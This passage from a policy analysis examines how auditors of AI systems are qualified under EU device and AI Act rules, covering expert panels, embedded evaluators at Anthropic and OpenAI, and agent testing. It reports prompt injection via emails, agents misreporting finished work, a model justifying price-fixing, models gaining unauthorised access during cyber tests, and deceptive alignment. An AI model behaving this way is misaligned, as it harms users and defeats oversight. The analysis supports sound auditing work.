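The device regulation's expert panels take sharing further. Under the 2017 text, a notified body that assesses a class III implant, or certain class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines, must usually submit its report on the clinical evidence to a panel appointed by the Commission. The panel may give an opinion, normally within 60 days. The notified body still makes the decision, but must explain why if it does not follow the advice. Manufacturers of some high-risk devices can also consult a panel before beginning clinical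 studies.

One panel handles requests from every notified body in a shared queue, which suits knowledge that each body needs only once or twice a year. A similar panel for rare AI techniques would be worth trying. The existing panels offer limited help with AI because they concentrate on clinical evidence for implants and devices that deliver medicines, and most medical software is neither. A panel also adds a step to the procedure and can answer only the questions it receives. For example, a notified body that did not suspect a shortcut in the training data would have no reason to ask about one.

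### Training and personal certificates

Training is the only remedy that adds reviewers. MDCG recommends methods such as the "mirror review", in which a trainee and an experienced reviewer assess the same file at the same time and the experienced reviewer then evaluates the trainee's work. This tests the trainee's judgement on a real case, but it occupies two people with one file, so it is hardest to arrange when reviewers are scarce.

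Team-NB estimates that training a staff member takes 12 to 18 months. Someone who started in January 2027 would finish between January and July 2028, just before the AI Act's requirements for products take effect. This makes the present surplus of reviewers a good opportunity, because those without enough files could learn to assess machine learning instead of losing their jobs.

The number of AI files may limit how many people can qualify this way. At two applications a year, a trainee who needed five full assessments would need two and a half years, even if every AI file went to them. If the files were divided between codes for images, text and signals, qualifying for any one code would take much longer. Notified bodies could partly solve this by letting trainees practise on completed files, though MDCG's guideline refers to assessments the person has carried out.

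Personal certificates could make better use of people who already have the skills. Under MDCG's rules, a notified body may count a new colleague's experience at another body, but it must still collect evidence and authorise the person again. An independent certificate in testing image models, issued under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people, would save each employer from repeating that part of the check. It would also help an expert who works for several notified bodies.

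The approvals for welders under the pressure equipment rules are a useful precedent, but a welder can prove competence by making a joint that an examiner then tests. A written exam for AI reviewers would mostly test vocabulary. A better exam would give candidates several models, some with planted faults, such as training data containing a hospital marker that reveals the diagnosis. Examiners would count how many faults each candidate found and how many sound models they wrongly rejected.

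Even a good certificate would cover only the technique. It would not show that its holder understood radiology or the notified body's procedures, so the body would still have to decide which files to assign to that person. The certificate would also go out of date. NBOG suggests reviewing each person's full competence at least once every three years, which may not be often enough for AI.

The exam results could also help authorities decide how finely to divide the codes. If reviewers trained on text models found nearly as many planted faults in image models as the image specialists did, one code could cover both groups and their clients would wait less. If the text reviewers found far fewer, authorities would have evidence for keeping the codes separate.

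## General-purpose models: competence without a fixed use

A vertical code names the product or use that an auditor understands, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model may answer a patient's question, write a shop's advertisements and look for bugs in a bank's software. Even an auditor with all 14 of the AI Act's vertical codes would have a code for at most the first of these. The auditor would have none for the worst uses, such as planning a cyberattack, because no regulated product has that purpose.

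Test results are also harder to interpret when a model has no fixed use. The Michigan researchers could explain what a wrong answer from the sepsis model meant because they knew how doctors and nurses used its alerts. Someone testing a general-purpose model has to choose a user and a task first, and the result may not hold for other users or tasks.

### What AIH 0301 leaves open

Once a company builds a product on such a model, the product has a use and therefore perhaps a vertical code. Its technique code will be AIH 0301, which covers generative AI and everything based on general-purpose models. Three products that would all need this code show how little it specifies:

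- A medical program summarises a patient's notes. There is no single correct summary, so the auditor needs clinicians to grade the results, and has to check that different clinicians give similar grades. They must also notice omissions, such as a missing allergy.
- A talking toy answers children's questions. The auditor has to hold long conversations as a child would and try to draw out dangerous advice.
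- An emotion-recognition tool picks one of six emotions for each face. The auditor can count its errors for different groups of people, much as for an ordinary image model.

An auditor that had tested only tools like the third could receive AIH 0301 without ever having graded a page of generated text.

The code does correspond to some shared skills. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to repeat each test and judge whether any differences are due to more than chance. The auditor also has to check whether the company would notice if its supplier replaced the underlying model with a new version. But these skills would not help an auditor recognise a missing allergy.

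### Outside assessments under Article 75(1e)

EU law treats general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. Most of these products follow the usual rules. For example, the chest-scan program needs a notified body under device law whatever model it uses.

For a few systems, the July 2026 amendments created another route, in Article 75(1e). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, is responsible for the outside assessment of these systems. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the task immediately if a body does the work badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. The Commission presumably also chooses the notified body, which the provider does in the ordinary procedure, so the body has less reason to please the provider.

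The route covers only systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The law excludes AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, along with some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Of the remaining systems, only biometric ones ever need an outside assessment.

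| System | Supervisor | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion-recognition tool from the company that built the model | AI Office | A notified body, for the Commission* |
| The same tool from a start-up that licenses the model | National authority | A notified body that the start-up chooses* |
| Hiring assistant from the company that built the model | AI Office | The company |
| Chest-scan program from the company that built the model | National authority | A notified body, under device law |

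*Unless the provider has fully applied official standards or common specifications and assesses the system itself.

The AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who built the model. This part of the article does not contain the exclusion for regulated products, so a symptom checker inside a search engine might come under Article 75(1e) if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment. Even so, only a few systems a year will probably go through this route.

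Under the draft, the AI Office "may entrust" assessments to notified bodies. BSI asked whether these bodies would carry out full assessments, run particular tests or only advise. It also asked how the Commission would select them, and whether a positive result would lead to CE marking (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements). BSI wanted notified bodies to have a permanent role, which would also bring it business.

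The final text settles the last point by changing "may" to "shall". It also refers to assessments that Article 43 already requires, so the notified body will probably do the ordinary assessment for a different client. But the Commission may entrust "tests or assessments", so the task could be narrower. The article contains no selection criteria. For the emotion-recognition tool, the Commission could look for bodies with AIB 0203 and AIH 0301, but if several had both codes, the codes would not show which had tested a general-purpose model on faces or voices.

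BSI also doubted that the AI Office had enough expert staff. The amendments provide for adequate resources, but this route should need far fewer people than supervising the models themselves, because it covers so few systems and notified bodies do the work.

### Who may evaluate the model itself

Annex XIV of the AI Act has codes only for AI systems, so no notified body can be designated to assess a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The experts must be independent of AI providers, have scientific or technical expertise in AI, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. A specialist in cyberattacks and a specialist in training data could both meet these criteria, so the AI Office has to decide which of them each evaluation needs.

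The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily to show how they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security concerns the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system
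- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Companies that sign this chapter must normally use outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. A qualified evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk being evaluated, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential information. The code therefore defines competence by hazard type, without using that term.

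The code suggests several alternative qualifications for evaluators, including a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, having designed a widely used evaluation method for it, or three years of applied work in a directly relevant field. A virologist could qualify through applied work without having tested a model, but under the code, the team as a whole should combine technical and subject knowledge. Device law, by comparison, requires both a relevant degree and four years of experience.

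The main weakness is that the company decides whether an evaluator is qualified. No authority has to approve the choice in advance or publish a scope. A company may also go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it gives a company that dislikes scrutiny a reason to set its requirements high. The code also has limited legal force because, according to the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, following it does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

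### Auditors already specialise by hazard

The organisations that test the most capable models began dividing the work by hazard before any law required it. SecureBio focuses on biology. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit, focuses on loss of control. METR (2025) set a goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of this kind.

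Testing a general-purpose model for a biological risk can take several kinds of expertise. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. *SecureBio*, an entry in an unofficial index of Anthropic's model documentation, describes a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that would pass this screening and still assemble into a harmful virus. To judge the answers, the team needs a molecular biologist who can tell, without building a design, whether it would work, and someone who knows how the screening software flags sequences. It also needs an AI specialist, because a model that refuses or gives a poor answer may do much better with different instructions or better tools. Everyone involved has to store the results securely, since a successful answer is itself dangerous.

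SecureBio worked with the consultancy Deloitte and the laboratory company Signature Science to develop longer virology tasks, in which a model has to plan how someone could acquire a pathogen from start to finish.

Many biological tests are simpler. Epoch AI, a research group, examined companies' model documentation and found that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was among the most common. Anyone who can run software could administer such a test and report the score, but it takes a biologist to judge how much a high-scoring model would help someone with no laboratory experience. An authority that accepted a list of completed tests as proof of competence could therefore approve auditors who can run the tests but can't interpret the results.

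Assessing the risk of loss of control requires quite different knowledge, and expertise in virology would be of little help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. An assessor has to judge whether that reasoning reliably indicates what a model will do, and whether a company's monitoring would catch a model that worked against the company.

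This competence is hard to certify because the science is unsettled. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. An authority can check whether a laboratory measures a pesticide correctly by sending it a sample containing a known amount. The authority has no comparable sample for loss of control, although an exam with planted faults might come close.

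### Scope by contract

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside auditors work inside their companies. The auditors' contracts partly serve as a designation, since they determine what each auditor may examine.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert in testing the most capable models and to understand how such tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Evaluators must also be independent and hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

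These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic applies them itself. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture's task covers testing models and their safeguards as well as assessing alignment, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That money could train many new auditors. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, but this does not prove that it can detect a deceptive model.

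OpenAI followed on 16 November with four auditors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the scope of each agreement.

| Auditor | What it assesses at OpenAI | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the means of aligning or controlling them or their successors | May publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
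| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | May not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

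The four scopes are much narrower than "loss of control", and each requires a different skill. Goodfire's researchers study models' internal workings, while Transluce has to judge the quality of someone else's tests. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months examining training, testing and internal use, and may explain publicly what limited its work.

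The most detailed account of such terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of past runs. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI can request redactions, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

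A designation limits an auditor to what it has shown it can do, while these contracts limit it to what the company is willing to reveal. Transluce might be able to assess how OpenAI trains its models, but this pilot covers only tests run after training. Unless the auditor explains a narrow scope, readers therefore can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge or the permission to do more. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI granted and refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

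Critics have focused on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four auditors credible but says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

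Access matters for competence because some skills are useless without it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. But more access does not make up for missing skill. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

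Redactions make that expertise difficult for outsiders to judge. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto publication of a METR review altogether, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report. The newer arrangement gave METR much more evidence, but readers saw less of it. METR could publish its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is this ambiguous, the conclusion depends heavily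 on the auditor's judgement, which readers cannot check.

### Licences in US bills

US lawmakers have disagreed about whether evaluators should need official approval. Three bills from 2024 and 2025 show the range of options:

- California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have had to follow state regulations and good auditing practice but would not have needed a licence.
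- The VET AI Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would have created voluntary guidelines for outside evaluations and a committee to recommend what qualifications and professional licences evaluators should have.
- California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for dealing with hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could have tailored the plan to one part of the AI market.

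SB 813 comes closest to the EU's system of designation. It would have approved an organisation based on one plan for all the hazards, whereas the code of practice asks for expertise in the specific risk being evaluated. A general licence to evaluate AI would have the same weakness as AIH 0301, since an excellent cybersecurity firm could use it to assess biological risks. SB 1047 would have avoided misleading people about auditors' competence in this way, but only by leaving developers to judge it themselves. A licence that listed hazards separately would be more useful than a general licence or SB 1047's approach.

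### What carries over from medical devices

The rules on authorising staff would be the easiest to adopt. An auditor of general-purpose models could write the same kind of qualification criteria and staff matrix as a device body, with hazards in place of device codes. The matrix might list one person as authorised to judge whether a virus design would work, and another as authorised to judge whether the model showed its full capability. OpenAI's screening of Transluce's staff covers security and conflicts of interest, not competence. Any auditor could publish its criteria now, without a new law.

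The device rules on experience and independence would need more adjustment. MDCG's guideline of five full assessments under a code would exclude nearly everyone in a field where assessments this deep are still new. The three-year ban on assessing a former employer would also be a problem, because many of the best evaluators have presumably worked for one of the few companies that build the most capable models. A large auditor could assign these evaluators to assess other companies, but a team of six might lose half its members. OpenAI's protocols do include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

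An auditor's ties to companies and regulators are a further complication. METR relies on donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, and it provides technical help to the European AI Office. In device law, the authority that supervises auditors has to be independent of them. If the AI Office approved auditors of general-purpose models, it would have to keep METR's advice separate from any decision about what METR may audit.

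Written conditions would work well because they can narrow a broad code without a new list. An authority could grant AIH 0301 "including only systems that choose from a fixed list of answers", which would suit the auditor that had tested only emotion-recognition tools. For an evaluator specialising in biology, the condition might be "excluding judgements about whether a laboratory procedure would succeed". Both would meet MDCG's requirement that conditions match what the staff know.

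Mixed teams are already normal, as SecureBio's work with Deloitte and Signature Science shows. Device law adds one person in charge of the whole project and final reviewers who check the result. Separate contracts make this oversight harder. If Apollo found signs that a model was undermining its training, and Goodfire found nothing unusual inside the same model, someone would have to work out whether the findings conflicted. The lead auditor that Brundage and colleagues propose for more demanding audits could do this.

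An accreditor of general-purpose auditors would also need the right to examine auditors' files, as device authorities can examine reviewers' files, and access to the unredacted evidence. The accreditor could not tell from the published version of METR's October assessment whether METR had interpreted Anthropic's records well.

A fixed list of products carries over worst. It works for devices because a heart valve has one purpose, which the manufacturer states and which hardly changes. A list of hazards is shorter and suits general-purpose models better, but it will also have gaps. For example, METR's October assessment examined how much AI speeds up AI research, which bears on loss of control but is not itself one of the code of practice's four risks. An authority could therefore keep the list of hazards broad and have each auditor maintain a public list of the tests it can perform, as laboratories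 with flexible scopes do. An auditor that moved from question-and-answer tests in virology to judging DNA designs would then have to add the new test to its list and show that it had validated the test before offering it to a client.

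## Agentic systems: what the auditor must be able to test

In the AI Act's list of technique codes, AIH 0401 covers systems based on "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes ...", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But AIH 0301, which covers systems based on general-purpose AI models, already covers most agents, since an agent typically contains such a model, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. An authority designating an auditor for agents therefore has to decide which of the two codes to grant, or whether to require both.

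### Four readings of AIH 0401

| Reading | What AIH 0401 would cover | What its holder would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Leftovers | Only agents that no other code covers | Skill with a few unusual agents; auditors of ordinary agents would need AIH 0301 |
| All agents | Every agent, in place of AIH 0301 | Skill in testing what a system does, but not necessarily what it writes |
| Added layer | Every agent, alongside the code for its model | Skill in testing tools, permissions and memory, on top of AIH 0301 |
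| Teams | Only systems made up of several agents | Skill in testing how agents work together |

The first reading best fits the words "not covered by other codes", but it leaves the mention of agentic AI with almost nothing to refer to, because agents built on general-purpose models would fall under AIH 0301 and those that follow written rules under AIH 0101. The second reading gives the mention a purpose but doesn't fit the words before it. It would also let an auditor receive AIH 0401 without showing that it can judge generated text, although most agents generate text as well as take actions.

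The third reading applies "not covered" to the technology instead of the whole system. AIH 0301 covers the model, and no other code covers the planning and tool use around it. This reading is the most useful for finding a competent auditor. It also fits the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, which, in the EUR-Lex text, calls for a "multi-dimensional typology" of AI systems.

Under the fourth reading, "agentic AI" covers only more sophisticated arrangements of several agents, which the Commission notes is how people sometimes use the term. Auditors of single agents would then need only AIH 0301, whose holders may have tested nothing but chatbots.

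The Commission has not chosen between these readings and calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". Until it issues guidelines, each authority will have to choose a reading itself.

### What an agent adds to its model

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine common categories, from customer service to healthcare. Nearly all share one design, a large language model that can call outside software (tools). Their legal position depends on where they are used, what they can do and whose rights they affect, rather than on this design. These factors also shape an agent's behaviour, so testing the model alone leaves much of the agent untested.

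Permissions are the clearest example. A company may instruct a model not to delete emails, but the model may delete them anyway, perhaps because an email it reads contains a hidden instruction. A reliable limit must be set outside the model. If the mailbox connection is read-only, the agent cannot delete anything even if the model tries. An auditor therefore has to examine the connections and try the forbidden action. This is ordinary security work, but someone who has only graded generated text may never have done it.

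Tools also multiply the possible behaviours. An agent that chooses among k tools at each of n steps can follow up to kⁿ sequences of tool calls, or up to a million with ten tools and six steps. Nobody can test them all, so the auditor has to know which ones could do serious harm.

An agent that keeps notes between sessions may behave differently after three months of use than it did on the first day. Tests that always start with an empty memory will not reveal this, so the auditor needs to run long trials, or trials that begin with realistic or deliberately misleading notes.

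The auditor must also be able to test how an agent reacts to broken software, late replies and other people's mistakes. An agent may misreport its own work. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported tasks as complete although the systems they had worked on showed otherwise. An auditor who relied on the agent's log would miss this, so the auditor has to check the system the agent worked on, such as the calendar or the bank account.

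Nannini and colleagues find almost no validated methods for evaluating agents, so an authority cannot simply check whether an applicant has mastered a standard test. An exam in which applicants look for planted faults would work for agents too.

### One model as two agents

Suppose a company builds two agents on the same general-purpose model. One, for a hospital, reads referral letters, decides how soon each patient needs a scan, books the scan and texts the patient. The other, for a furniture maker, monitors stock, requests quotes from suppliers, places orders and pays invoices.

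The hospital agent is probably a medical device, because it judges how urgent a patient's condition is. If device law requires an outside assessment, the auditor needs AIP 0111 and, on the third reading, both AIH 0301 and AIH 0401. An agent that only filled time slots that staff had chosen would probably not be a medical device. The purchasing agent needs no outside assessment under the AI Act, so a furniture maker that wanted one would have to judge the auditor's competence itself.

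| | Hospital scheduling agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Repeated runs; permissions; memory; hidden instructions in letters | Repeated runs; permissions; memory; hidden instructions in suppliers' emails |
| Domain | Which symptoms cannot wait; how clinics reuse cancelled appointments; which patients do not read text messages | Normal prices; delivery terms; who may approve an order or change a supplier's bank details |
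| Hazard | Late treatment; discrimination; disclosure of health data | Payment fraud; overspending; illegal agreements on price |
| A revealing test | Submit two letters with the same symptoms, one in poor English, and compare the dates | Send an invoice in a known supplier's name with a new bank account |

The technique row is nearly the same for both agents, so an auditor of one could reuse many of the same methods on the other. The other rows differ almost completely between the two agents. A fraud specialist might confirm that the hospital agent resists hidden instructions but not notice that it books a patient with signs of a stroke for an appointment six weeks away.

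Illegal agreements on price are a realistic hazard. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business test after earlier calling it unethical. Asking the purchasing agent whether it approves of price-fixing would therefore prove little. The auditor has to test the agent in a situation where price-fixing would pay, for example by having a rival's buyer suggest that neither company offer more than a certain price for oak. Someone on the team must know enough competition law to recognise an illegal agreement when the agent calls it "market coordination".

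Both audits should also examine where people intervene. Nannini and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. It says that an agent should have human oversight if it combines input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. The hospital agent combines all three. A technical specialist can confirm that the software asks a member of staff to approve each booking, but it takes someone who knows hospitals to judge whether a receptionist who approves 300 bookings a day would spot a wrong one.

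### Testing a team of agents

The hospital might replace its agent with three, one to read letters, one to rank patients and one to make bookings. The law is unclear on what the auditor would then be assessing. Nannini and colleagues note that a lead agent with three specialist agents under it could count as one AI system or as four, depending partly on whether the company also sells the specialists separately. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) says that the Commission's draft treats such a combination as a single system for the purpose of deciding whether it is high-risk. If auditors follow the same approach, they have to test the agents together as one system.

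There is good evidence that testing a team's agents separately is not enough. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

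No program could both catch 95% of the cases and keep the average cost within $1,000. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within $1,000 means treating at most 14 patients and missing at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

Each team consisted of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager gave each coder one part of the work, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5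 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The second task was a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An auditor could not have predicted the sepsis result from a single agent, or even from the same team's work on the news task.

In the sepsis task, the teams did worse mainly because no member took responsibility for the whole program. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents led by an average of 24 points, which fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

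The remedies matter for auditors because some that look sensible did not work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat and several kinds of review, including reviews focused on safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. A good auditor would run the whole team many times and read the records to find out whether any agent saw a problem and left it to another. An auditor used to human organisations might instead be reassured by a review step in the company's documents.

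The exact figures would not apply to a real hospital, because the study covers only Claude models and the researchers deliberately set conflicting goals. But real hospitals also have to weigh safety against cost, and a company that divides work among agents gives each agent the same opportunity to ignore the overall result.

### Running the tests safely

An agent can do real damage during a test, so the auditor has to give it something safe to act on, such as a copy of a hospital's booking system, and make sure it cannot reach the original.

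Even specialists can make mistakes when setting up tests of agentic systems. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same partner had built all four test environments. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

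An earlier account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), names the partner as Irregular, the cyberattack specialist. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. An auditor can therefore be an expert in a hazard and still fail to contain a test of it.

Anthropic says the companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs while the tests ran, and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. Thorough review is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records containing the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case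 as serious.

A faulty test environment also makes the results harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence and acted recklessly, though it still believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If the environments had been sound and the instructions accurate, the investigators would not have had to work out what the models believed about their surroundings.

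An agent may behave differently in a simulated environment, so isolating it is not always the right choice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own incidents with one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Testers there had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. An auditor therefore needs to know how to cut off an agent's internet access and be able to judge when to allow it.

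A safe test of the hospital agent might use invented patients and a messaging service that delivers nothing. A test of the purchasing agent might use a dummy bank and testers who play the suppliers. Before starting the agent, the auditor should try to send a message or a payment out of the environment. An authority could examine this competence directly by giving an applicant a test environment with one hidden open connection and asking whether it is safe to begin.

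### Changes that reopen the scope

An auditor competent to assess an agent in January may not be competent to assess it in June, because the agent may have changed. The AI Act's nearest concept is "substantial modification", a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee or plan for and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

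Whether a change needs a new assessment and whether it needs a different auditor are separate questions. Retraining the hospital agent on a new set of letters could be a substantial modification that the same auditor can easily assess. But if a company plans from the start to add phone calls a year after release, adding them might not count as a substantial modification, so it might not trigger a new assessment even if it needs a different auditor. The auditor should therefore check its scope against the company's plans as well as the current agent.

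| Change | What the auditor may now lack |
|---|---|
| A new version of the same model | Usually nothing, but it has to repeat its tests |
| The hospital agent starts to phone patients | Experience with speech models |
| The hospital agent moves from planned scans to the emergency department | Knowledge of emergency care |
| The purchasing agent may pay without approval | Knowledge of payment fraud |
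| The purchasing agent negotiates with other companies' agents | Knowledge of competition law; experience of testing several agents together |
| Either agent keeps notes between sessions | Methods for long trials |
| Either agent may find and connect new tools by itself | A way to know in advance which skills the audit requires |

The last change is the most troublesome because the AI Act calls for written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, and a provider cannot have one with the operator of a tool that the agent discovers after release. Nannini and colleagues describe the resulting assessment as a snapshot of a set of tools that may already have changed. A company could avoid this problem by limiting the agent to an approved list of tools, and an auditor without broad security expertise should probably insist on one.

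An agent can also change without anyone altering it, as its memory grows or it finds new ways to combine its tools. Nannini and colleagues distinguish this drift from two simpler cases. If an agent chooses among tools the auditor has already assessed, it is working as planned. If it keeps training on new data in a way the assessment did not cover, the result may be a substantial modification. Drift is harder to classify because it does not happen at an identifiable moment. The criteria in the Commission's general guide to product rules include whether a software update has unexpectedly changed the product's function or made it riskier, but drift can happen without an update.

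Nannini and colleagues recommend that companies save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and set limits that trigger a review. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot lawfully go on sale in the EU. The July 2026 postponement of the requirements for high-risk systems means that this conclusion does not apply yet, but the reasoning should hold once they take effect, since a provider that cannot trace an agent's changes cannot show that the agent is still the one the auditor assessed.

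Customers can change an agent's purpose too. Suppose a hospital buys a general office agent and sets it to rank referrals by urgency. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), someone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose may take on the provider's duties. The hospital might then need a notified body for medical devices, and any auditor that had examined the agent for its maker might have no medical knowledge.

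*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. These could usefully recommend that auditors review their own competence whenever an agent gains a new kind of tool, user or permission.

### Whether tools need their own codes

The MDT codes for production technologies in medical device law are a possible model. Similar codes for an agent's tools would have some appeal, because someone who can test a payment connection can seldom judge a referral letter.

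Codes for particular software products would go out of date within months, so codes for the kinds of action that tools allow would be better. Six might be enough: reading private data, changing records, contacting people, spending money, running code and controlling equipment. A company should have this information anyway, since Nannini and colleagues consider a full inventory of an agent's external actions the provider's first task.

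MDT codes leave out minor production technologies. Copying that rule for agents would be dangerous, because an agent's least-used tool may be its most harmful. The purchasing agent, for example, might read a thousand emails for every payment it makes. The MDS rule of assigning every code that applies would suit tools better. MDT codes also rely on the auditor being able to visit a supplier if necessary, which is impossible when the agent chose the supplier an hour ago.

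Six more codes would also make reviewers harder to find, because combining the AI Act's 112 pairs of codes with six kinds of action would give 672 combinations. Written conditions would be an easier way to start. If the Commission's guidelines allowed conditions on AI Act codes, an authority could grant AIH 0401 "excluding agents that can make payments" to an auditor with no experience of fraud.

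Test environments do not fit the MDT model, because a production process belongs to the product, while a test environment usually belongs to the auditor, which may use it for many agents. Competence with test environments would fit more naturally under ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory accreditation, which already covers a laboratory's facilities and methods. The accreditation body could watch the laboratory check that an environment is sealed, and ask for a new demonstration whenever the laboratory rebuilds it or hands the work to a partner.
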